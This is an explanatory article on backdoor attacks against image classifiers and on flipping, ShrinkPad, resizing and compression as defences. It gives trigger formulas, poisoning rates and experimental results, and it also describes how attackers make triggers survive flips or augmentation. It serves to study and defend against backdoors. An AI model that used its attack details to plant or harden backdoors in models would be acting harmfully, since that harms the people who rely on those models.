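# Flipping, resizing, blurring and JPEG compression as defences against image backdoor triggers

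## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does transforming the image first aim to do?

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from a training set of labelled pictures to give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the network during training. The network labels ordinary images about as accurately as a network without a backdoor, but it outputs a label the attacker chose whenever an image carries a trigger, which may be a small square in one corner or a faint pattern over the whole picture. Attackers can plant backdoors because many developers download trained networks, gather training pictures from the open internet or pay a cloud service to run the training.

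One of the simplest defences is to flip, shrink, blur or compress every image before the classifier receives it. This aims to change the trigger so that it no longer matches the pattern the network learned, while keeping the object in the picture recognisable.

### How poisoned images plant the backdoor

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with "deer" as the attacker's label. To poison a training photograph of a truck, for example, the attacker overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels near the bottom right corner with a black-and-white square and changes the label from "truck" to "deer". The attacker does the same to other pictures until a quarter of the training images carry the square. This share is called the poisoning rate.

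Training then adjusts the network's weights as usual to reduce the average error over poisoned and untouched images together. Only the square separates the trucks labelled "deer" from the thousands labelled "truck", so the network lowers its error by associating the square with "deer". The trained network labels a new photograph of a ship "ship", but labels the same photograph "deer" when the square is added to its corner. One network in the experiment labelled 91.9% of trigger-free test images correctly and assigned every triggered image from the other nine classes to "deer".

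A buyer who checks such a network on ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. They backdoored a network that reads handwritten digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also trained a traffic-sign detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square appeared on them. It did so for about 90% of the triggered stop signs in the test set, and for a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it. Some groups of artificial neurons in this detector became active only when the trigger was present.

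The poisoning rate can be far below a quarter. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked a face recogniser by adding 57 pictures of people in a particular pair of sunglasses to about 600,000 training images. The sunglasses then worked as a trigger more than 90% of the time.

### The stamping formula

Li and colleagues describe the making of a poisoned image with one formula:

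x_poisoned = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ x_trigger

Here x is the original image, x_trigger is an image of the same size that contains the trigger pattern, and ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The symbol α is a grid of weights between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Where α is 0, the original pixel is unchanged.

An opaque patch has α = 1 inside the square and α = 0 everywhere else. A pixel of brightness 200 (on a scale from 0 to 255) under a black part of the square becomes 0 × 200 + 1 × 0 = 0, and the original value is lost. A faint blend uses a smaller α. With α = 0.2, the same pixel becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 0 = 160, which is darker but still mostly determined by the original picture.

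Researchers report results for two different triggers under the name "Blended attack". Chen and colleagues proposed the attack with a single weight for the entire image, so the trigger covers everything. Li and colleagues tested a version with α = 0.2 only inside the 3×3 square, which makes the trigger a translucent patch. A defence that works against the patch may still fail against the full-image trigger.

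### The main kinds of trigger

"BadNets" has become the usual name for an opaque patch trigger of any size. On 32×32-pixel images, *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) used a 2×2 patch, while *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) used a 6×6 patch, which has nine times the area. A Blended trigger, in the original sense, mixes a second picture into the first at low weight. For the second picture, Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise.

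Both of these attacks normally leave mislabelled pictures in the training set, so a person looking through it could notice a truck labelled "deer". Label-consistent attacks avoid this by stamping the trigger only on pictures that truly belong to the target class. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that stamping alone did not work, because a network can learn to recognise a real deer without the trigger. They therefore distorted each picture slightly first to make its own features hard to learn from, and the network came to rely on the trigger. They also put mirrored copies of the trigger in all four corners so that training augmentation, the random crops and flips that developers apply to images during training, could not hide it.

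Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, also kept the labels correct. Their trigger for traffic signs, now known as SIG, is a set of faint vertical stripes. It adds Δ sin(2πjf/m) to every pixel in column j, where m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the image and Δ is their strength. They trained with f = 6 and Δ = 20. The stripes are added to the image rather than blended with it, so the original does not fade.

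Two other attacks alter the whole image instead of pasting something into it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image with a fixed field that moves pixels by small, smoothly varying distances. The attacker controls the training as well as the data, and also trains the network on differently warped images with their true labels, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) rounds the image's colours. By default it keeps 5 bits per colour channel, which gives 32 levels of brightness instead of the usual 256, and it spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide the steps between levels. Here too, the attacker controls the training.

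Any image is a sum of waves, from low frequencies that make up broad areas of light and dark to high frequencies that make up edges and fine grain. Frequency-domain triggers alter some of these waves. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) alter one middle and one high frequency in the colour information of each 32×32 block. The resulting change in the pixels is tiny at any one point and extends over the entire picture. Such a trigger can still leave a trace in the high frequencies, because natural images hold most of their energy in the low ones (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*). *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) describes two other methods. An attacker can filter the high frequencies out of the trigger to avoid leaving traces there, or mix the low frequencies of a second image into the first. The eye does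 not notice the mixing, but it remains visible in the image's frequencies.

### Where the idea of preprocessing came from

Researchers first tried such preprocessing against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a normally trained network mislabels them. The attacker typically computes the alteration from the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) proposed JPEG compression as a defence in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*. They reasoned that JPEG discards detail that people don't see, and that adversarial changes lie in that detail. In one of their examples, a network classified an altered stop sign as a speed limit of 100, and compression restored the correct label. Two earlier studies had tried JPEG, one of them at a single quality setting; Das and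 colleagues varied the setting systematically.

A backdoor is a fault that somebody has trained into a network on purpose, whereas Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor attacker also has more freedom. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *DeepSweep* that an adversarial change must stay within a strict bound, but a trigger can have any size, position and content. An operation that removes faint noise may therefore leave a solid white square almost unchanged. The attacker also chooses the trigger before training and can prepare it for likely defences.

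### Classifying a changed copy of the image

Li and colleagues define the transformation defence as classifying T(x) instead of the image x, where T is a transformation such as a flip, and leaving the network unchanged. They aimed the defence at static triggers, which have the same appearance and position in every training and test image, and they had found that moving a trigger patch by two or three pixels could make it fail. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't move it alone, but can move or alter it by transforming the whole image.

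The defence relies on the training images showing trucks of many shapes and in many positions, but the trigger in only one form. The network should therefore still recognise a truck after a small change to the image, but may no longer respond to the trigger. There is less reason to expect the defence to work when this difference in variety is small, for instance because the trigger also varied during training.

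The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what each side knows and can do, requires only that the defender can send images to the classifier and read the labels it returns, as a customer of an online service can. The defender doesn't need the network's weights, clean images or any knowledge of the trigger. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023) includes a table of what various defences require, and lists only this "black-box" access for ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads it back to size with zeros. Pruning or fine-tuning the network requires both its weights and clean images.

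This defence requires little, but it can make the model worse at recognising harmless images. The defender does not know which images carry a trigger, so they have to transform all of them, and in normal use nearly all are harmless.

### Three measures, and why one is not enough

Write f for the classifier, S(x) for an image after stamping and T for the transformation. Recent studies report three rates:

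- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images for which f(T(x)) is the true label.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered images for which f(T(S(x))) is the attacker's label. The usual definition, which Tsipras and colleagues state formally, leaves out images that belonged to the attacker's class to begin with.
- Poisoned accuracy is the share of triggered images for which f(T(S(x))) is the true label.

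Attack success and poisoned accuracy do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose the trigger is stamped on 100 test images, none of them of deer. Without a defence, the classifier calls all 100 "deer", so attack success is 100% and poisoned accuracy is 0%. Now suppose that after some transformation the classifier calls none of them "deer", but labels only 35 correctly and gives the other 65 some other wrong label, such as "ship" for a truck. Attack success has dropped to 0%, but poisoned accuracy is only 35%.

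Real results come close to this. When Yu and colleagues applied ShrinkPad to the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 100% to 0.56%, but poisoned accuracy reached only 36.85%. Miah and Bi got similar results for SIG, with attack success at 0.1% and poisoned accuracy at 36.1%.

Clean accuracy helps to locate the cause of such errors. In the Blended test of Yu and colleagues, it was 59.14%, so the transformation had already greatly reduced accuracy on harmless images. Accuracy fell further, to 36.85%, on images with the trigger, probably because some of the noise pattern remained. In their BadNets test, the two figures were almost equal, at 57.99% and 57.85%, so the patch no longer mattered and practically all the remaining error came from the transformation and the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

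Poisoned accuracy is also easy to misread because it doesn't start at zero. With no defence, Yu and colleagues report 100% attack success and 10% poisoned accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their count evidently includes the tenth of the test images that already belong to the attacker's class, for which the attacker's label is correct. If so, a defence that leaves poisoned accuracy at 10% has not corrected any of the predictions the attack changed.

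### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from five collections of pictures.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, in colour | 32×32 | 10 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, in colour | 15×15 to 250×250, usually rescaled to 32×32 | 43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, in greyscale | 28×28 | 10 |
| Imagenette | Ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet | Varies; 256×256 in the tests by Yu and colleagues | 10 |
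| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | Varies; usually cropped to 224×224 | 1,000 |

Image size matters because researchers often set the strength of a transformation in pixels. Shrinking by four pixels removes an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only a sixty-fourth of the width of an image 256 pixels across. Triggers also do not always grow in proportion to the image. Yu and colleagues enlarged their patch from 2×2 to 9×9 pixels when they moved from the small images to the large ones, but its share of the image's area fell from about 0.4% to about 0.1%.

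## How closely must a patch trigger match the one seen in training?

A transformation can change a patch trigger's location in the image, its appearance, or both. Li and colleagues measured the two effects separately on CIFAR-10. They defined a trigger's location as the position of the bottom-right pixel in the smallest box around it, and its appearance as the colours and arrangement of the pixels inside that box.

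Stamping a 3×3 patch onto a quarter of the training images backdoored two widely used networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The patch was made of black and mid-grey pixels (values 0 and 128) and always sat in the bottom right corner. When test images carried the same patch in the same place, the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

### Moving the patch

Li and colleagues then stamped the unchanged patch at other positions in the test images. Moving it two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut attack success from 100% to below 50%.

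*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) describes a similar test with an even steeper drop. The attacker pasted a small picture of a butterfly into the bottom left corner of 150 CIFAR-10 training images of deer and labelled them "horse". The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned data, then pasted the same butterfly into test images of deer, using 1,000 images for each placement.

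| Position of the butterfly in test images | Share classified as "horse" |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

A shift of one pixel made the attack fail on more than half of the images. A shift to the right weakened the attack far more than a shift upward, so tolerance depends on direction as well as distance. The two experiments differ in trigger, network and poisoning rate (25% versus about 0.3%), so neither one pixel nor three is a general limit.

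### Changing the patch's appearance

In the second test, Li and colleagues left the patch in its corner and changed its grey pixels from 128 to other values between 0 and 255. Attack success fell sharply as the grey pixels became darker, but did not fall when they became brighter. At 0, the whole patch is black and has no pattern. This suggests that the network needs enough contrast within the patch, not the exact shade used in training. Li and colleagues were more cautious, because a patch's appearance can change in many ways and they had varied only one value.

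Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found a similar result in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They trained networks on a faint trigger that changed pixel values by only 16 levels, then tested them with the same pattern at full strength. The full-strength trigger almost always succeeded for every target class where the faint one had succeeded more than 20% of the time. A trigger can therefore look very different from the trained one and work better, if it is a stronger version of the same pattern.

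Damage to the pattern has less predictable effects. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* includes nine attacks with triggers such as a rainbow, a tennis ball and sunglasses. When the researchers added random noise to the trigger alone, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the full brightness range, attack success ranged from 62.4% for the rainbow to 98.1% for a combined bug and butterfly. Success ranged from 40.0% to 96.0% when they kept only the central 64% of each trigger, and from 20.7% to 73.2% when they kept only the central 36%. Some networks had evidently learned to respond to a small part of the trigger, while others needed most of it.

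### Noise and colour shifts over the whole image

Li and colleagues also tested random noise and colour shifts on ResNet-34. Both change the whole image but leave the patch in place. For these tests they used a black-and-white patch, with pixel values 0 and 255, instead of the black-and-grey one. Their version of the Blended attack uses a translucent 3×3 trigger, and the label-consistent attack uses a faint trigger arranged symmetrically.

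The added noise changed every pixel by a random amount with an average of zero. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in percent.

| Standard deviation of the noise (in levels out of 255) | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.1 / 100 | 93.1 / 100 | 93.1 / 98.7 |
| 5 | 91.2 / 100 | 90.8 / 100 | 90.9 / 98.7 |
| 10 | 79.8 / 100 | 81.4 / 100 | 81.9 / 99.1 |
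| 15 | 58.1 / 100 | 64.5 / 99.9 | 65.1 / 99.4 |
| 20 | 36.4 / 100 | 46.0 / 99.5 | 44.6 / 99.6 |

The strongest noise made the network mislabel nearly two thirds of harmless images but stopped no BadNets attacks. Noise of 20 levels is small compared with the 255 levels between black and white. It is larger relative to the Blended patch, which changes a pixel by at most 0.2 × 255 = 51 levels, yet that attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. The network probably combines evidence from all nine pixels of the patch, so the random errors in individual pixels partly cancel out.

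Colour shifts barely reduced attack success. Li and colleagues randomly changed hue, contrast, brightness or saturation at four strengths, and the success rate for BadNets stayed at 100% in every test. The largest drop was for the label-consistent attack, from 98.7% to 92.6% under the strongest brightness change. Clean accuracy also changed little, except under the strongest hue shift, where it fell to between 85.8% and 88.5%.

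This can be consistent with the earlier finding that a darker patch works less well, because the two tests changed brightness differently. In the earlier test, the grey pixels could go all the way to black while the rest of the image stayed the same. The brightness function that Li and colleagues used multiplies the whole image by a random factor, between 0.6 and 1.4 at the strongest setting. A white pixel therefore keeps a value of at least 153, and the black pixels beside it stay black, so the patch retains most of its contrast.

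Li and colleagues concluded that defenders should use spatial transformations, which move the trigger and usually change its appearance. Their results do not rule out every defence that leaves the patch in place. Blurring, for example, mixes neighbouring pixels and can erase the pattern inside a patch, whereas noise and colour shifts act on each pixel separately.

### Why a network might tie a patch to a position

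VGG-19 and ResNet-34 are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum of the pixels under it. ResNet-34 then averages each filter's final outputs over the whole image before it chooses a label. One would therefore expect a patch to have the same effect wherever it sits.

The edges of the image break this symmetry. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image, and networks usually fill the missing area with zeros (zero-padding). Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* how this reveals position. When a filter 2k + 1 pixels wide slides along a single row, most pixels pass under all 2k + 1 of its weights. The a-th pixel from the left edge passes under only a + k of them if a is no greater than k. With a filter five pixels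 wide (k = 2), the first pixel passes under three weights, the second under four, and the third under all five.

A filter's only large weight can therefore be in a position that is never applied to the pixels at one edge of the image. Such a filter ignores a bright spot at that edge but responds to the same spot at the opposite edge. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5×5 filter to tell whether the same picture was in the top left or the bottom right of an image, and the network made no mistakes.

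In deep networks, the influence of the edges spreads inward. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions when the pictures were 128 pixels from the edge. No pixel in a CIFAR-10 image is more than 16 pixels from an edge.

Another experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert is close to the patch-trigger case. They placed a red and a green 4×4 block side by side on a black 32×32 image and trained a small network to identify which colour was on the left. In training, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was. The network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement, but 8.4% on images with top and bottom swapped. It had learned the vertical position, although the order of the colours was enough to solve the task. When the researchers extended the padding so that every filter weight was applied to every pixel, the network scored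 89.7% on both sets.

Other studies also find that networks encode position, but they disagree on whether removing padding prevents this. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that zero-padding causes networks to encode position and that networks without padding do not. In Kayhan and van Gemert's test with coloured blocks, however, the network without padding relied entirely on position and scored 0.2% after the swap. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), the averaging step in a ResNet doesn't erase position information because the network encodes it in which filters respond, and averaging keeps the filters' outputs separate.

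These studies did not involve backdoors, so they show only that a network can associate a patch with a position. Placing a trigger in the corner makes this easier. The example trigger in BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for testing attacks and defences, is a 3×3 white square that touches the right and bottom edges. Filters at that corner cover both the square and the zero padding beyond it. If the square moves inward by one pixel, a strip of the original picture separates it from the padding, and the filters' outputs change.

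However, a network need not depend on the trigger's position. When the attacker pasted the butterfly at random positions in the training images, the attack succeeded on 98.0% of test images with random placement, compared with 4.1% when the butterfly had been in one corner during training. Training with the trigger in only one place gives the network no examples of it elsewhere to learn from.

### Saliency maps and routing paths

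Li and colleagues also examined what changes in their networks when a transformation defeats the trigger. They first used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of the label the network chose. For an image with the trigger, the most influential pixels lay mainly in the patch. After they shrank the image by four pixels and padded it, the most influential pixels lay along the object's outline.

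Their other method looks for the parts of the network that matter most to a prediction. It attaches an adjustable gate to each channel (the output of one filter) in every layer, then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. The gates that remain open form a "critical data routing path". Li and colleagues computed these paths for 100 clean test images, the same images with the trigger, and the triggered images after the transformation. The transformed images' paths correlated strongly with the clean images' paths and less strongly with the triggered images' paths.

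Both results fit the idea that the transformed patch no longer sets off the backdoor and the network returns to recognising the object. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because both methods start from the network's prediction. The saliency map of a triggered truck shows which pixels affect the score for "deer", while the map of the transformed image shows which pixels affect the score for "truck", so the maps are likely to differ somewhat just because the label has changed. Similarly, a clean truck and a transformed truck that both receive the label "truck" should have fairly similar paths. Neither method can separate the effect of moving the patch from the effect of altering it, since shrinking does both.

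### When training augmentation also moves the trigger

Li and colleagues used random crops as training augmentation. They added four pixels of padding to each side of an image and cut out a random 32×32 window, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. They stamped the trigger after cropping, so the patch stayed in the same place throughout training.

Adding the patch before cropping would have produced very different training data. Of the 9 × 9 = 81 equally likely crops, 25 would leave a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner whole, 24 would cut off part of it and 32 would remove it completely. In all but one of those 25, the patch would move one to four pixels horizontally, vertically or both. The network would have trained on many of the small shifts that defeated the attack in the position test.

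The realistic order of stamping and cropping depends on the attacker. Someone who poisons a public dataset has to stamp the trigger on the images before the developer crops them, while an attacker who controls the training can stamp it afterwards.

Research code generally uses the second order. Li and colleagues write in *BackdoorBox* that most existing methods stamp the trigger only at the end of the sequence of image operations. Their toolkit lets users stamp it at any point, which they list as an advantage over the toolkits TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench. Many published attacks therefore probably used a trigger that varied unusually little during training, which is the easiest kind to defeat by moving the image.

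Turner and colleagues are an exception. They stamped the trigger first and then augmented the training images with random flips and crops of two pixels. A trigger in one corner became "essentially ineffective", even though the test images carried it in its original place. When the trigger appeared in all four corners, the attack was more successful with augmentation than without it. They suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, which makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger.

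That failure may be specific to label-consistent attacks, where the network can often learn the label without the trigger and so may never learn a trigger that keeps moving or disappearing. When the images are mislabelled, the network has to rely on the trigger. The butterfly attack used mislabelled images, and 150 of them, with the trigger placed at random, were enough for 98.0% success.

Some augmentations weaken the backdoor without shifting the whole image. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) tested CutMix and mixup on CIFAR-10 with a 4×4 patch. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, reduced attack success from 100% to 36%. Mixup, which blends two whole images, did not stop the attack.

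The order of the steps can therefore affect both whether the network learns the backdoor and how precisely the trigger must later match. The butterfly results show that placing the trigger at random over the whole image removes most of the sensitivity to position. Ordinary crops after stamping should reduce sensitivity to shifts of a few pixels, but none of these experiments repeated Li and colleagues' position test on a network trained that way.

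### Printed triggers and real objects

Photographing a trigger changes it even when no defence is applied. The camera's distance affects the trigger's size and position in the image, and the viewing angle distorts its shape. Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 test images carrying the patch and photographed them from near and far. Their ordinary backdoored network correctly labelled every photograph shown in the paper. A network they had trained on flipped and shrunken triggers labelled them all "deer". The same happened with photographs of objects very different from the training images.

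They report no success rates for these photographs and present only a few examples. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter workshop paper, describes the same photographic test, so it is not independent confirmation. The photographs also cannot show which change defeated the patch, because the camera altered several things at once.

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, ran a more systematic test on a face recogniser that distinguishes 2,622 people. Other researchers had backdoored it with a square trigger whose pattern they had computed from the network. Pasquini and Böhme shifted, rotated, resized, partly covered or recoloured the trigger before adding it to each photograph. Attack success was 89% with the unaltered trigger. Moving the trigger or covering parts of it reduced attack success the most, and shrinking it reduced success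 much more than enlarging it. Higher contrast raised attack success, in line with the tests of brighter and stronger triggers on CIFAR-10.

This backdoor was less fragile than the one in Li and colleagues' tests. Shifting the trigger towards the centre of the image made it more effective, and attack success stayed at 50% or higher under every change too slight to see. The photographs were larger than CIFAR-10 images, so a shift of a few pixels was smaller relative to the image. The attackers had also designed the trigger to produce a strong response in this network.

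Part of the measured success did not depend on the trigger. In photographs where the face did not overlap the trigger's usual place, the backdoored network assigned 32% of clean faces to the attacker's target person. The network without the backdoor was already poor at recognising these faces, and poisoning changed many of its errors to the attacker's label. In a second test, on an age-estimation network, attack success never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. Attack success can therefore remain well above zero after a change has disabled the trigger.

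Pasquini and Böhme also asked eight volunteers to hold a printed trigger beside their faces in front of a webcam, with a frame on the screen showing where to hold it. The attack succeeded about as often as with a digital trigger that had the same shift, rotation or size, although the network was usually less confident. This indicates that a trigger can still work after being printed and photographed if its position is right, which makes the change in position or size a more likely cause of failure in Li and colleagues' photographs.

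Real objects can work very well as triggers if the training photographs include them. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested objects worn on or near the face on three face recognisers, with a poisoning rate of 25%. Attack success was 81% to 100% for every object except one, which reached 58% to 85%. A worn object's position and angle vary between photographs, so the network had to learn a trigger that varies. The Post-it note on a real stop sign in the original BadNets work may have succeeded for a similar reason, since signs appear at many positions and sizes in road photographs.

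Networks that tolerate variation in a trigger may also respond to things the attacker never intended as triggers. An earlier version of the study of worn objects, *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, found that for most of the triggers, other objects accidentally activated the backdoor. It also found that lower image quality made most triggers less effective, while lighting made no difference. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) found realistic accessories that activated a backdoor the attacker had trained with a different accessory.

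## How do flipping, shrinking with padding and random resizing stop a trigger?

Flipping, ShrinkPad, random resizing and random rotation each move the whole image, including the trigger, in a different way. Simple geometry is enough to work out how far each operation moves a patch and which patches it barely moves.

### The operations step by step

In an image with columns numbered 1 to W, a left-right flip moves each pixel from column j to column W + 1 − j and leaves it in its row. In a 32×32 image, a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner covers columns 30 to 32. The flip moves it 29 columns left, to columns 1 to 3, and mirrors its pattern. The flip involves no randomness and discards no pixels.

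ShrinkPad-k takes an image W pixels wide and W pixels high and works as follows:

1. Shrink the image to W − k pixels per side with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones.
2. Choose two random whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and k.
3. Place the small image on a black W×W canvas, leaving a empty columns on its left and b empty rows above it. The other k − a columns and k − b rows are on the right and at the bottom.

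Li and colleagues say only that the padding is random. The simplest reading is that every pair (a, b) is equally likely and that each image gets a new pair.

Their toolbox BackdoorBox sets up the defence for CIFAR-10 with the options `size_map=32`, `pad=4` and `deterministic=True`. A comment in its online instructions describes `size_map` as the size to shrink to, which is misleading because CIFAR-10 images are already 32 pixels wide. Under the published definition, 32 is the original size and the image shrinks to 28. In the toolbox paper, Li and colleagues explain `deterministic` only for attacks, where it makes results reproducible. The option doesn't have to give every image the same padding, because a program can make results reproducible by starting its random number generator from the same seed in every run and still choose a new offset for each image.

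*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* introduced random resizing with padding as a defence against adversarial examples. The method resizes each image to a random size, then randomly pads it with zeros. Combined with a network trained on adversarial examples, it came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, with a score of 0.924. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. These scores do not measure how well the method works against backdoors.

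A random shift-rotate-scale operation rotates and scales each image about its centre by random amounts, shifts it by a random distance and fills the uncovered areas, usually with black. An example in BackdoorBox uses angles up to 10° in either direction, shifts up to a tenth of the image's width and scales between 0.8 and 0.9. There, the attacker applies the operation during training so that the network learns a trigger that varies, but a defender could apply the same function to incoming images.

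With those settings, scaling a 32×32 image moves a 3×3 corner patch 1.5 to 2.9 pixels towards the centre along each axis. Rotating the image by 10° moves the patch about 3.6 pixels, and the shift can move it up to three pixels in any direction. These movements can add up or partly cancel out.

### Where ShrinkPad puts a corner patch

If a point is d pixels from the left edge of the image, ShrinkPad-k moves it to a + d(W − k)/W, a shift of a − kd/W pixels. At the right edge, d equals W and the shift is a − k, so the right edge of the picture moves between 0 and k pixels to the left. The same formula with b instead of a gives the vertical shift.

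ShrinkPad-4 shrinks a 32×32 image to 28×28 and pads it back to 32×32. The top and left padding can each be 0 to 4 pixels wide, so the smaller image has 25 possible positions. A patch from the bottom right corner returns to that corner only when both are 4 pixels wide. If all positions are equally likely, this happens 4% of the time. ShrinkPad-2 has nine positions, so the patch returns about 11% of the time. In general, the chance for ShrinkPad-k is 1/(k + 1)².

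Li and colleagues tested Flip and four strengths of ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 against the opaque BadNets patch, its translucent Blended version and a label-consistent attack. The attacker's label was "deer" in all three attacks. For the label-consistent attack, they stamped a faint symmetrical trigger on a quarter of the deer images, or 2.5% of the training set. The table shows attack success in percent, first for VGG-19 and then for ResNet-34, along with the calculated chance that a single corner patch returns to its corner.

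| Defence | Chance of return | BadNets | Blended patch | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95.6 / 98.7 |
| Flip | 0% | 1.1 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 95.7 / 98.8 |
| ShrinkPad-1 | 25% | 91.8 / 58.1 | 94.8 / 50.0 | 93.2 / 64.0 |
| ShrinkPad-2 | 11% | 22.7 / 14.9 | 40.8 / 18.2 | 67.1 / 24.2 |
| ShrinkPad-3 | 6% | 2.6 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 6.5 | 19.8 / 11.1 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 4% | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 3.7 / 4.8 |

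The geometry gives the right trend, but attack success falls much faster than the chance that the patch returns to its corner. ShrinkPad-1 returns the BadNets patch to its corner only a quarter of the time, yet the attack still succeeded on more than half of the images with ResNet-34 and on 91.8% with VGG-19. The patch moves at most one pixel along each axis, so the trigger must still work on VGG-19 after nearly all such shifts.

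ShrinkPad-2 moves the patch by at most one pixel along each axis in four of its nine positions, or 44% of the time. If the trigger still worked after all of those shifts but no larger ones, attack success would be 44%. If it worked only when the patch did not move, attack success would be 11%. All four results for BadNets and the Blended patch lie between these two figures.

ShrinkPad-4 does better than the calculation suggests. The BadNets patch should return to its corner in 4% of the images, but attack success was only 1.5% to 1.6%. Some of those successes probably had nothing to do with the trigger. After a flip moved the patch to the opposite corner, the networks still labelled 0.8% to 1.1% of the images "deer", and most of these were probably ordinary mistakes. So the patch seems to have failed most of the time even when it was back in its corner.

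### What interpolation does to the patch

Shrinking also changes the patch's appearance, which could explain this. Take one row of the image whose last three pixels belong to the patch and are white, black and white (255, 0 and 255), next to a grey pixel of brightness 100. Plain bilinear interpolation from 32 to 28 pixels computes the last three pixels of the new row like this:

- 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 255 ≈ 200
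- 0.21 × 255 + 0.79 × 0 ≈ 55
- 0.07 × 0 + 0.93 × 255 ≈ 237

The differences between neighbouring patch pixels fall from 255 to about 145 and 182. The picture beside the patch now contributes 36% of the innermost pixel, so the patch looks slightly different in every image. The same happens vertically. ShrinkPad-2 does less damage, since the three pixels become about 229, 26 and 247 and the picture contributes only 17% of the innermost one.

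Loss of contrast is probably not the whole explanation, because randomly changing the contrast of the whole image did not weaken BadNets. Shrinking also alters the patch's shape and its boundary with the picture, which those contrast changes left intact.

The evidence for interpolation is indirect because it depends on each image getting its own random offset. If one offset applied to a whole test run, the 4% could not be used to estimate the expected attack success in that run. A direct test would shrink the image and add all the padding on the left and at the top. Every bottom-right patch would then return to its corner, so any drop in attack success would come from the shrinking or the black border. Li and colleagues did not report such a test.

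### Why flipping failed against a symmetrical trigger

Flipping barely changed the success rate of the label-consistent attack, which went from 95.6% to 95.7% on VGG-19 and from 98.7% to 98.8% on ResNet-34. Li and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's symmetry. They followed the original attack's settings, which put mirrored copies of the trigger in all four corners of the image. A flip swaps the bottom left and bottom right copies, and each lands exactly where the other was.

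The stamping formula shows that this works for any left-right symmetrical trigger. Write T for the flip. Flipping a stamped image gives:

T(S(x)) = (1 − T(α)) ⊗ T(x) + T(α) ⊗ T(x_trigger)

If the trigger and its grid of weights are symmetrical, then T(α) = α and T(x_trigger) = x_trigger. The right-hand side becomes S(T(x)), which is the flipped picture with the same trigger the network learned.

Flip can also fail against a trigger in a single corner if the developer randomly flips training images after the attacker has stamped them. About half of the poisoned images would then show the patch in the bottom left corner during training, and the network could learn to respond to the patch in either corner.

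ShrinkPad does disturb the four-corner trigger, because it brings the copies closer together. The shrunken image is smaller than the canvas, so the copies can't all be in their corners at once. One copy is still in its corner whenever a and b are each 0 or k. This always happens with ShrinkPad-1, and it happens in 44% of cases with ShrinkPad-2, 25% with ShrinkPad-3 and 16% with ShrinkPad-4. These chances are four times those for a single patch.

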